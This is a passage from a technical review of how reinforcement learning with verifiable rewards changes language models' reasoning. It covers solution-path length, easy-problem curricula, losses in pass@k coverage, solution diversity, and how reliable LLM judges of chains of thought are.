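where $T$ is the number of additions, $M$ measures how many the model can handle in one step, $\sigma$ is the risk of setting up a step wrongly, and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha$ at 1, $\sigma$ at 2% and $T$ equal to $M$, accuracy is 24% with two steps, 30% with six and 24% with twenty. The best length increases with the difficulty of the problem and decreases with the ability of the model. Among the Qwen2.5 models, Wu and colleagues found that the best length on difficult competition problems fell from 14 steps at 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps at 72 billion.

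They then applied reinforcement learning to a small model that had been trained equally on doing 24 additions in 5, 6, 8, 12 or 24 steps. The five-step chains were right 96% of the time and the 24-step chains 68%. Reinforcement learning gradually moved the model towards five steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct likewise wrote shorter responses as GRPO improved its accuracy on programming problems, though the extra weight that GRPO gives each token in a short answer may also have contributed in that run.

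Wu and colleagues call this a simplicity bias, where "simple" means short. Given the parity results, it looks more like a bias towards accuracy, which favours long chains on some tasks and short ones on others.

Wu and colleagues also prove that gradient ascent eventually settles on the most accurate length. As with Chen and colleagues' similar result, this could take a very long time if the best length started out rare. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, no length was rare at the start.

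### Practising on shorter versions of a problem

Even a reliable method can be hard to learn if the model almost never completes it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that including short problems in the training data can solve this. In the paper's task, the model sees the links of two separate chains, each with $n$ points, and a starting point on one of them. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point.

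The most efficient method is to follow the links forward, one at a time. But the model could also earn the reward by moving back and forth along the right chain until it happened to reach the end. At the start of training, it is somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end of a chain, the model learns to step forward almost every time, after a training time proportional to $n^2$. It can apply the method from any starting point, including those that need more steps than any training problem. (The theorem also requires the remaining training problems to be very long, though this made no difference in experiments.) If every training problem starts far from the end, the model hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

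Rewarding correct final answers does little to reinforce the right steps in a long problem, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the model takes the right step 80% of the time, and any wrong step leaves its final answer with a 50% chance of being correct. It then solves a two-step problem 82% of the time and a thirty-step problem 50.06% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 81% would increase its success rate by 0.8 percentage points on the two-step problem but by only about 0.03 on the thirty-step one.

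The theory covers a transformer with a single simplified layer and exact gradients. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on language models using systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. They trained one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and one that had learned simpler versions of the task in pretraining, then evaluated both on the hardest problems.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, difficulty 15 | Task-pretrained model, difficulty 20 |
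|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All difficulties | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier only | 91.6% (up to 10) | 78.7% (up to 17) |

Both models did much better on the hardest problems after training on easier ones, even when the training included none of the hardest problems. Training on very simple problems alone did not work. The models trained only on the hardest problems still solved about half of them, so leaving out easy problems did less harm in practice than in the theorem.

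These results seem to contradict the evidence that easy problems narrow what a model can solve. The difference may depend on whether the easy and hard problems require the same path. In the chain task, short and long problems both reward a forward step. In the decimal example, the plain questions reward comparing digits, which doesn't help with the sums. Qu and colleagues' small experiment is consistent with this explanation, since an easy problem interfered less with learning a hard one when the two were related.

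*RL Grokking Recipe* makes a more direct comparison. The task was to write programs, in a programming language the researchers had invented, that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the target problems, the program had to recognise a given sequence of colours. The model mastered these problems almost completely after practising on other pattern-matching problems, but not after practising on similarly difficult problems that treated the colours as binary digits.

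### Better steps make longer chains possible

A chain can also be rare because it has many steps and the model sometimes gets a step wrong. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a ten-step chain 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR gives models new abilities by making each step more reliable. In their example, a model that is right 30% of the time on each of five steps solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, and has about a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts. Raising accuracy on each step to 70% increases the success rate to 17%.

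They tested the idea on four invented systems of algebra, including encrypted directions and sequences of knitting instructions. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems that each required a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards. Their average success rate was about 60%, far too high for lucky sampling to explain. The product of the success rates on the individual steps also predicted success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

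This shows that training can make a model solve problems it practically never solved before. But the chains were not necessarily hard in Bu and colleagues' sense, because a chain can be rare without any single step being unlikely. Suppose instead that one of the ten steps has a probability of 0.1% and training improves only the other nine, from 70% to 95%. The model's chance of completing the chain rises about 16-fold but remains small, going from 0.004% to 0.063%, and its pass@128 rises from 0.5% to 8%.

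The training also often made Llama and Gemma models worse at single operations they had previously mastered, while Qwen models mostly kept these skills. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the objective, which rewards average performance without ensuring that a model keeps any particular skill.

Other researchers disagree about whether models can combine skills that they have practised only separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned individual calculations in a finite number system, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five of them together. Reinforcement learning worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the models could do the individual calculations. The paper notes that Yuan and colleagues (2025) had found that reinforcement learning can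 teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve*, it only helped models that already combined skills to do so in longer chains. Wang and colleagues started from general-purpose models, which had presumably met many multi-step calculations in pretraining, and this may be why their models needed no examples of longer chains.

*OMEGA* (2025) also gives reasons for doubt. Models trained on separate mathematical skills often reached more than 69% accuracy on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, by contrast, a model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, such as a moving container or gravity. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems in several combinations it had never practised, up from almost none before training.

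*RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that code is easier to combine, because a program can include both pieces. Wang and colleagues' test problems are even easier to combine, since they repeat the same kind of operation. A mathematical problem that mixes two skills often requires the solver to see how they fit together. That insight may be the unlikely step, and practising the skills separately wouldn't make it more common.

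### Longer and larger training runs

Some researchers argue that most experiments stop too soon to show what reinforcement learning can do. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. First-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

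NVIDIA's researchers took several measures to keep the model's outputs varied. They sampled at a high temperature, allowed larger increases than decreases in a token's probability, and skipped problems that the model always or never solved. They also used a weak KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference with a recent copy of the model. With a fixed reference, the penalty pulls the model back towards its original mix of paths. After a reset, it pulls the model towards its mix at the time of the reset. The penalty therefore no longer reverses a rare path's earlier gains, but it also no longer helps restore a path that has become less likely.

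The reported gains don't show whether rare paths became common, because first-attempt accuracy also rises when a model takes its usual paths more consistently. The evidence from ProRL, a related recipe for training over thousands of steps, is more specific. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that ProRL expanded what a model could solve on puzzles made of letters in a grid, where the base model had done badly.

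Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that a ProRL model trained with 16 samples per problem stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and got worse if training continued. It began to improve again when they increased the number of samples to 512. A path with a probability of 0.4% has a 6% chance of appearing at least once among 16 samples and an 87% chance among 512, so training with larger groups rewards many more rare successes.

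Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for large groups. In their model of a single update, rewarding sampled correct tokens and penalising sampled wrong ones can never lower the total probability of correct tokens. The risk comes from tokens that the model didn't sample. If the sampled tokens earn more reward than penalty, the update lowers the scores of all the others, including correct ones. The size of this effect depends on a sum in which a token with probability $p$ contributes, on average,

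$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. This shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so with enough samples the total probability of correct tokens should rise.

But a rising total doesn't protect each correct path. Exact gradients correspond to an unlimited number of samples, and in the earlier example with many wrong answers, they nearly eliminated the rare path even as accuracy rose. Liu and colleagues report that large groups raised the probability of every correct token in their simulations. However, the 10,000 correct tokens started essentially equally likely, so the simulations didn't test whether a rare one could keep up with a common one.

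The clearest case of a model learning to do something it almost never did before comes from the robot-sorting puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, so its average success rate was very probably below about 0.02%. Ordinary GRPO failed because no sampled program ever earned a reward. For about 100 steps, the researchers instead rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, then returned to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 more steps. Then its success rate jumped, and it ended up solving nearly all of them.

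The long wait is consistent with a model learning from very few successes. Each training step used 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.1% would have produced less than one correct program per step. Partial credit was essential, and a reward for the final answer alone doesn't provide it. Partial credit also has limits, since the same method left the model with a success rate of zero on a harder family of puzzles. In the bouncing-ball task, the trained model still solved almost no problems that needed a new idea, such as recognising that a particular starting position makes the motion repeat forever.

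Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger model to supply the missing successes. They sampled up to 256 answers to each problem to find problems that the model under training could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. The stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the model under training learned from them through SFT before continuing with GRPO. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training.

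Sixty or so written solutions are a tiny amount of data, and GRPO probably did much to make their methods common. But the solutions may also have introduced steps that the models would never have sampled, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. When Cai and colleagues used standard RLVR without the written solutions, average pass@256 fell by 0.5 points.

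## Does training reduce the set of problems a model can solve?

RLVR can remove a model's only way of solving a problem, but it can also make a rarely used solution path common. To find out which happens more often, researchers test a model on the same problems before and after training, with many attempts at each. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which reported that models could solve fewer problems after training, even though they became much more accurate.

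### Base models catch up after many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. They drew 128 to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks, ranging from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

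The curves also crossed for models trained on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. This matters because critics say that base models often reach right answers in mathematics through bad reasoning.

The trained models solved few problems that the original models did not. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the original had missed. The trained model's outputs are less random, but this explains only a small part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

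They also conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in the base models. Their evidence is that the base model gives low perplexity to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. But perplexity averages over every token. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, so a hard path in Bu and colleagues' sense would have almost the same perplexity as an easy one.

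The loss also took time to appear. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in coverage. In a comparison that used the 150-step GRPO model, models trained with three other algorithms had a pass@256 between 69.2% and 69.7%, no worse than the base model's.

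### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's average score can stay the same even if it starts solving some problems and stops solving others. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the starting and trained models on each problem. It counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. The problems covered mathematics, science, programming, logic puzzles and factual questions, and each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem.

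| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the losses were small compared with the number it kept. ProRL lost about 7% of the problems that its starting model could solve, and the two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. Chance affects these counts, since an unchanged model may solve a problem in one set of samples and miss it in another. With equal numbers of attempts, however, chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain 16 gains and 23 losses but not 48 gains and 175 losses.

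The totals combine very different tasks. On a difficult graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL was right 96% of the time at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the trained model had solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts, which fits the earlier reports that ProRL can expand the set of problems a model can solve.

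Wu and colleagues also compared SFT with DAPO, a variant of GRPO designed to encourage exploration, using the same base model and problems. After DAPO, pass@256 on Minerva fell from 63.2% to 55.2%, as the model gained 12 problems and lost 34. After SFT it rose to 66.9%, with 28 gained and 18 lost, although the SFT model was less accurate on the first attempt. SFT trained on supplied solutions, so the comparison is better evidence about where new solution paths come from than about which method forgets less.

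A model might do badly on a benchmark only because the problems differ from those it trained on. To rule this out, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many of the training problems were solved. They treated a problem as solved once any sample during the run had answered it correctly, and they gave the base model the same number of samples. The model in training had solved more problems at first, but eventually the base model had solved more.

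Song and colleagues found that, after GRPO training, the model gave fewer different answers to unsolved problems than the base model did. If the model learned each problem separately, GRPO would have left its answers to those problems unchanged, so training on the solved problems evidently narrowed its range of answers to the others. Because the study counted final answers, it doesn't show which reasoning paths disappeared.

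*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) finds the losses concentrated among problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Correct solutions to these problems are rare enough to be missing from many training groups, but common enough that the base model has a fair chance of finding one within 256 attempts.

### The result depends on the starting point

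In some runs, coverage rises before it falls. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Pass@256 rose from 23% to 60% in the first 50 steps and then fell to 39% by step 275, so the final model still solved more problems than the base model.

Much of the early rise probably came from learning the answer format, because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid form. Zhou and Li therefore measured the loss of solvable problems from step 50. At step 275, the model still solved none of the problems it had missed at step 50, at least within 320 attempts.

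*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a similar early rise in a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning first discovers dormant reasoning patterns and then sharpens them. That may be right, but the same curve could appear if the pretrained model often failed to finish its answers properly.

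### The reply from overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute what the fall means. They argue that most updates in standard RLVR couldn't raise pass@256 even if they worked perfectly. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the derivative of pass@k is

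$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The gain in pass@256 from a small increase in $p$, the probability that a single sample solves the problem, shrinks very quickly as $p$ grows. Raising $p$ from zero to 0.1% adds 23 percentage points to the problem's pass@256. The same 0.1-point increase adds 1.7 points if $p$ starts at 1% and practically nothing if it starts at 12.5%.

RLVR often samples eight answers per problem. Chen and colleagues reason that a problem with one correct answer in eight has a success rate of about 1/8, and so a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but still moves probability towards the paths the model already takes most often. They call such updates overtraining.

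One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. During the run, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Over the first five epochs, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from about 26% to 37.3%, while average pass@256 fell from 79.7% to 75.2%. Over the next 15 epochs, pass@1 barely changed, reaching 37.7%, while pass@256 fell to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would therefore have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 but avoided only about half of the loss in pass@256.

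Chen and colleagues also argue that the falling average hides new abilities. On three benchmarks, the base model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of these after two epochs and 38 after twenty. Over the full run, it also lost the ability to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. This is four losses for every gain, close to Wu and colleagues' ratio for ProRL, so the two sides largely agree about the net effect.

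The evidence for the gains is weaker than the evidence for the losses. Of the 38 problems gained, 21 had only one correct answer in 256 samples after training, and just three had five or more. Of the 152 lost, 32 had at least five correct answers before training. If a problem's success rate hadn't changed, five correct answers across two equal sets of samples would all fall in the set drawn before training only 3% of the time.

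Chen and colleagues point out that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which a single lucky answer can't explain. But bad luck when the base model was tested could explain it. If a model has a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and training doesn't change that, it has a 37% chance of failing all 256 attempts before training and a 40% chance of solving the problem at both of two given checkpoints afterwards. The base model solved at least 61 problems exactly once, so it probably missed many similar ones by chance. Sampling the base model a second time would show how many gains appear without any training.

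The invented algebras in the previous section provide better evidence that RLVR can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. After training, the model had high success rates on many problems it had previously failed 128 times.

**Training only on failures.** In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues grouped problems by how many of eight attempts the model got right, and trained on one group at a time. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that training on hard problems alone preserves coverage better. However, Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a fixed reward of −1 instead of GRPO's relative scores, so their training on unsolved problems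 consisted entirely of penalties.

That makes the experiment hard to interpret. As the number of successes in a group rises from zero to eight, the updates change from all penalties to all rewards. Zhu and colleagues had already found that penalties preserve variety and rewards reduce it, so we would expect much the same results even if the difficulty of the problems made no difference. Penalising only the wrong answers to problems the model often solves would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of using penalties or rewards.

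### One success in eight

The argument's shorthand can also mislead, because one success in eight attempts doesn't show that the success rate is 1/8. Zhou calculates that a problem with a 1% success rate has a 7.7% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of eight. Over 20 epochs, the chance of this happening at least once is 80% if the success rate stays the same.

Such a problem isn't saturated. Its pass@256 is 92%, which falls to 72% if training halves the success rate from 1% to 0.5%. How often one success is misleading depends on the training set. If the set contains four problems with a 1% success rate for every one with a 12.5% rate, 43% of the problems with exactly one success in eight attempts would have the lower rate.

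Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse error, counting a problem as unsolvable when the model can solve it, is even more common. If a model's pass@256 on a problem is 99%, it will still fail all of eight attempts 87% of the time. The problems without an observed success therefore include many that the model can already solve.

The derivative also describes only how an update affects the problem being trained on. The benchmark problems are not in the training set, so any change in their pass@256 comes from what the model learned on other problems. An update on a solved problem can help or harm the model's performance on the benchmark problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model, for example, learned to follow long chains by practising on short ones. So the claim that these updates can't expand what a model solves is too strong.

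### Gating the updates

Chen and colleagues' proposed training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, handles the uncertainty about $p$ more carefully than the shorthand does. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $m$ successes in $n$ attempts, this gives a Beta distribution for $p$, and the method weights the problem by the expected value of the derivative:

$$u(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[k(1-p)^{k-1}\right], \qquad p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(m+1,\, n-m+1)$$

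With $k$ at 256 and eight attempts, the weight is 8.73 for a problem with no successes and 0.27 for a problem with one. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues set $k$ to 16, which gives much more even weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19 for zero to three successes, and they skip problems with four or more. So the method they tested still trains on problems that count as solved under their argument. Its starting assumption is also generous for a difficult training set, since it implies an expected success rate of 20% after one success in eight attempts.

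They combined the gating with an existing method that gives rewards for correct answers a weight of 0.3 and leaves penalties at full strength. The table compares the combination with the existing method alone and with REINFORCE, the basic form of policy-gradient training.

| Pass@256 (%) | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.2 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 53.3 |
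| REINFORCE | 92.0 | 68.7 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| Reduced rewards, 20 epochs | 94.4 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 53.3 |
| Reduced rewards, 5 epochs | 96.6 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 53.3 |
| Reduced rewards and gating | 96.6 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

Reducing the rewards recovered about half of the coverage REINFORCE had lost on the two middle benchmarks, and stopping after five epochs recovered much of the rest. Gating brought coverage back to the base model's level, and clearly exceeded it only on AIME, by ten points, or three problems out of 30. With gating, pass@1 was slightly lower than with reduced rewards alone (37.1% versus 38.9% on Minerva), but far above the original 24.4%. Each method was run only once, so small differences are unreliable. The results show that training can raise accuracy without much loss of coverage, but they are weak evidence that gating expands coverage.

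### Solved problems can still lose paths

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve within k attempts, so a problem can still count as solved when only one correct path remains. In the earlier example with an easy path at 40% and a rare one at 4%, losing the rare path would leave pass@256 at practically 100%. The loss would show up only on problems that the easy path can't solve. Pass@k can also fall when the model still takes a path but makes more mistakes along it. Several groups have therefore measured the variety of a model's solutions directly.

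Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and DAPO and sampled 32 solutions to each problem. The solutions became more alike in wording, logic and meaning as training went on. The researchers then grouped the solutions into clusters by recurring fragments of algebra. Most training problems ended up with two to four clusters. About 45% had at most two, compared with 22% of problems not in the training data.

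This shows that solutions converge on a few forms, most strongly for problems the model trained on, but it provides little evidence about rare paths. The clusters come from fragments that recur across solutions. A path with a 1% probability has only a 0.4% chance of appearing three or more times in 32 samples, so it would almost never form a cluster, before or after training. The clusters also include wrong solutions, and two clusters may contain the same idea in different notation.

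**Counting kinds of correct solution.** d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a set of tasks called ModeBench, with a checker that identifies both whether an answer is correct and which kind of solution it is. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that belong to kind $c$, they measure variety as

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

which is the probability that two correct answers are of different kinds. Unlike the number of different solutions in a fixed number of attempts, it doesn't rise just because the model is right more often.

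Training Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on five types of task reduced the variety of its solutions in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training, that number fell to as few as 22. Highly accurate models can also produce little variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

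The solutions ModeBench counts are certain to be correct, but its main measure mostly reflects the common ones. For the model with paths at 40% and 4%, the measure is 0.17. A path with 1% of the correct answers contributes only about 0.02, so its disappearance would be hard to notice. In graph colouring, different kinds of solution are also different answers, and two colourings may be identical except for swapped colours. The Countdown and algebra tasks are more relevant to the question about reasoning, because the model can reach the same answer by different routes.

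Countdown puzzles are small enough for a program to find every valid solution, so Zhou and Li could count lost puzzles and lost solutions separately. Of the 91 puzzles their model solved at step 50, it still solved 58 (64%) at step 275, but it found only 31% of the individual solutions from step 50 again. On the 58 puzzles it solved both times, the share of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 56% to 29%. It failed to solve the other 33 puzzles in 2,048 attempts each, so its success rate on any one of them was very probably below about 0.15%.

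Zhou and Li then compared the model's probabilities at steps 25 and 275 for valid solutions written by the program, to find where the missing solutions had become unlikely. The probability of each token had fallen by a factor of about 90 on average up to the first arithmetic operator, but by a factor of only 1.3 after it.

The model could still finish many solutions that it no longer started on its own. Zhou and Li found 28 cases in which solutions with a particular opening, such as "4 ×", no longer appeared in any of the model's 320 attempts. When they supplied the opening, the model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, about as often as at step 50. These solutions are hard in Bu and colleagues' sense, because the model must take one unlikely step before a series of steps that it handles well. However, Countdown leaves very little work after the opening, and mistakes later in the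 chain would matter more in longer problems.

Zhou and Li found signs of the same narrowing in ordinary mathematics. RLVR raised the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B on six benchmarks from 37.9% to 51.0%, while pass@64 stayed at about 76%. The share of its solutions with a distinct sequence of calculations dropped from 78% to 44%. But RLVR raised the pass@64 of an OLMo-3 model that had already been through SFT and preference training from 78% to 83%, and hardly changed its share of distinct sequences.

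One of the problems asks how many cookies a baker made last year, given how many are left today. The original Qwen model worked backwards from today's total in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After RLVR, the model didn't do this in any of its 64 attempts. It usually set up an equation instead, and it still solved the problem.

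## Are the rare paths worth keeping?

The Qwen model lost nothing on the cookie problem when it stopped working backwards, because it could reach the answer another way. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of a base model's rare successes are right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and that a model that loses them has therefore improved.

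### Right answers by faulty reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and pass@1024 would then count the problem as solved.

Wen and colleagues' examples suggest that models also reach right answers through something better than random guessing. In one AIME 2024 problem, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, put its centre in the wrong place and still got the right answer, 480. Another problem asks for the chance that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The model sorted the 256 colourings by their number of blue corners and counted 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46 favourable ones. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. The model's last three counts are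 wrong, but both lists add up to 115, so its final answer was right. The exact cancellation suggests that the model remembered the answer, since the contest took place before its release. Neither luck nor memory would help with a new problem, so losing such a success does no harm.

To exclude these cases, Wen and colleagues count an answer only if it is right and a second model, the judge, approves the chain. If $D$ of $G$ sampled answers pass both tests, their measure is

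$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of $D$. If 10 of 1,024 answers are right and the judge approves two of them, pass@128 is 74% and the judged version is 23%.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, judged each chain three times. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR, on five mathematics benchmarks. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On the judged measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which the base model can't have memorised.

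The other benchmarks give the argument less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, a set of easier contest problems, the base model soon found approved solutions too. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and less restricted answer formats. But Yue and colleagues had found a clear lead for the base model on Minerva, and faulty reasoning doesn't seem to explain that lead.

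### Does an answer check remove faulty reasoning?

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a reward for right answers should favour sound reasoning. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's chains is sound, sound chains give the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and faulty ones with a lower probability $\beta$. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{faulty}} = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

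where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 30% of chains are sound, and sound chains are right 90% of the time and faulty ones 20%, the averages are about 1.0 and −0.43.

These averages combine very different chains. A faulty chain that happens to reach the right answer has the same advantage as a sound one, 1.2. If a faulty method gives the right answer 60% of the time, its average advantage is 0.39, so training reinforces it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's existing biases can produce such cases. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training preserves rare sound paths, because a common sound path can account for all of the group's gain.

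Their own training run shows both the effect and its limits. They repeated the DAPO recipe on 17,000 problems and had the judge assess the chains during training. Among right answers, the share with approved chains rose from the start, and the judged score on AIME 2024 improved within 20 steps. Problems counted as easier if the base model had solved them at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the responses. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so when every answer is right, it can't remove the remaining faulty chains. On the harder problems, the share of right answers rose faster than the share of those answers with sound reasoning.

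### Can a model judge a chain of thought?

All of this depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested it on 720 correct solutions by two recent Qwen models and several damaged copies of each. In one copy, they changed a single number in the middle of the chain and left the final answer alone. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the copies with a wrong number. Of two larger judges, one accepted 93% of both sets and the other accepted 98%.

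A human marker might also forgive a changed number in a long chain as a typing error if the later steps used the right value. Treating a rhombus as a square is a much bigger mistake. Wen and colleagues' judge also accepted most solutions with wrong final answers. Asking it three times offers little protection, because the same model can miss the same error each time.

The choice of measure also matters less for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and judged pass@k averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5-generation models and 4.1 points for the current generation. Newer models may reason more soundly, or their mistakes may be harder for a judge to detect.

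Leniency alone can't explain Wen and colleagues' result, since a judge that overlooks mistakes raises the base model's score too. The judge would have to treat the two models differently. It could reject terse but valid solutions from the base model, because its instructions list missing steps as an error. However, Mittal and Arike (2026) found in *C2-Faith* that three leading models tend to do the opposite, giving high marks for completeness even when much of the reasoning is missing. The judge could also overlook more of the trained model's mistakes if that model writes longer chains, since earlier work cited by Taşaltı and colleagues found judges less reliable on those.

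Human checks don't settle the matter. Wen and colleagues inspected many cases by hand and confirmed that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that valid reasoning supported most right answers in a manually checked random sample, particularly at larger k. Both findings can be true, because most right answers come from problems a model solves often, while the dispute concerns problems it solves once or twice in a thousand attempts.

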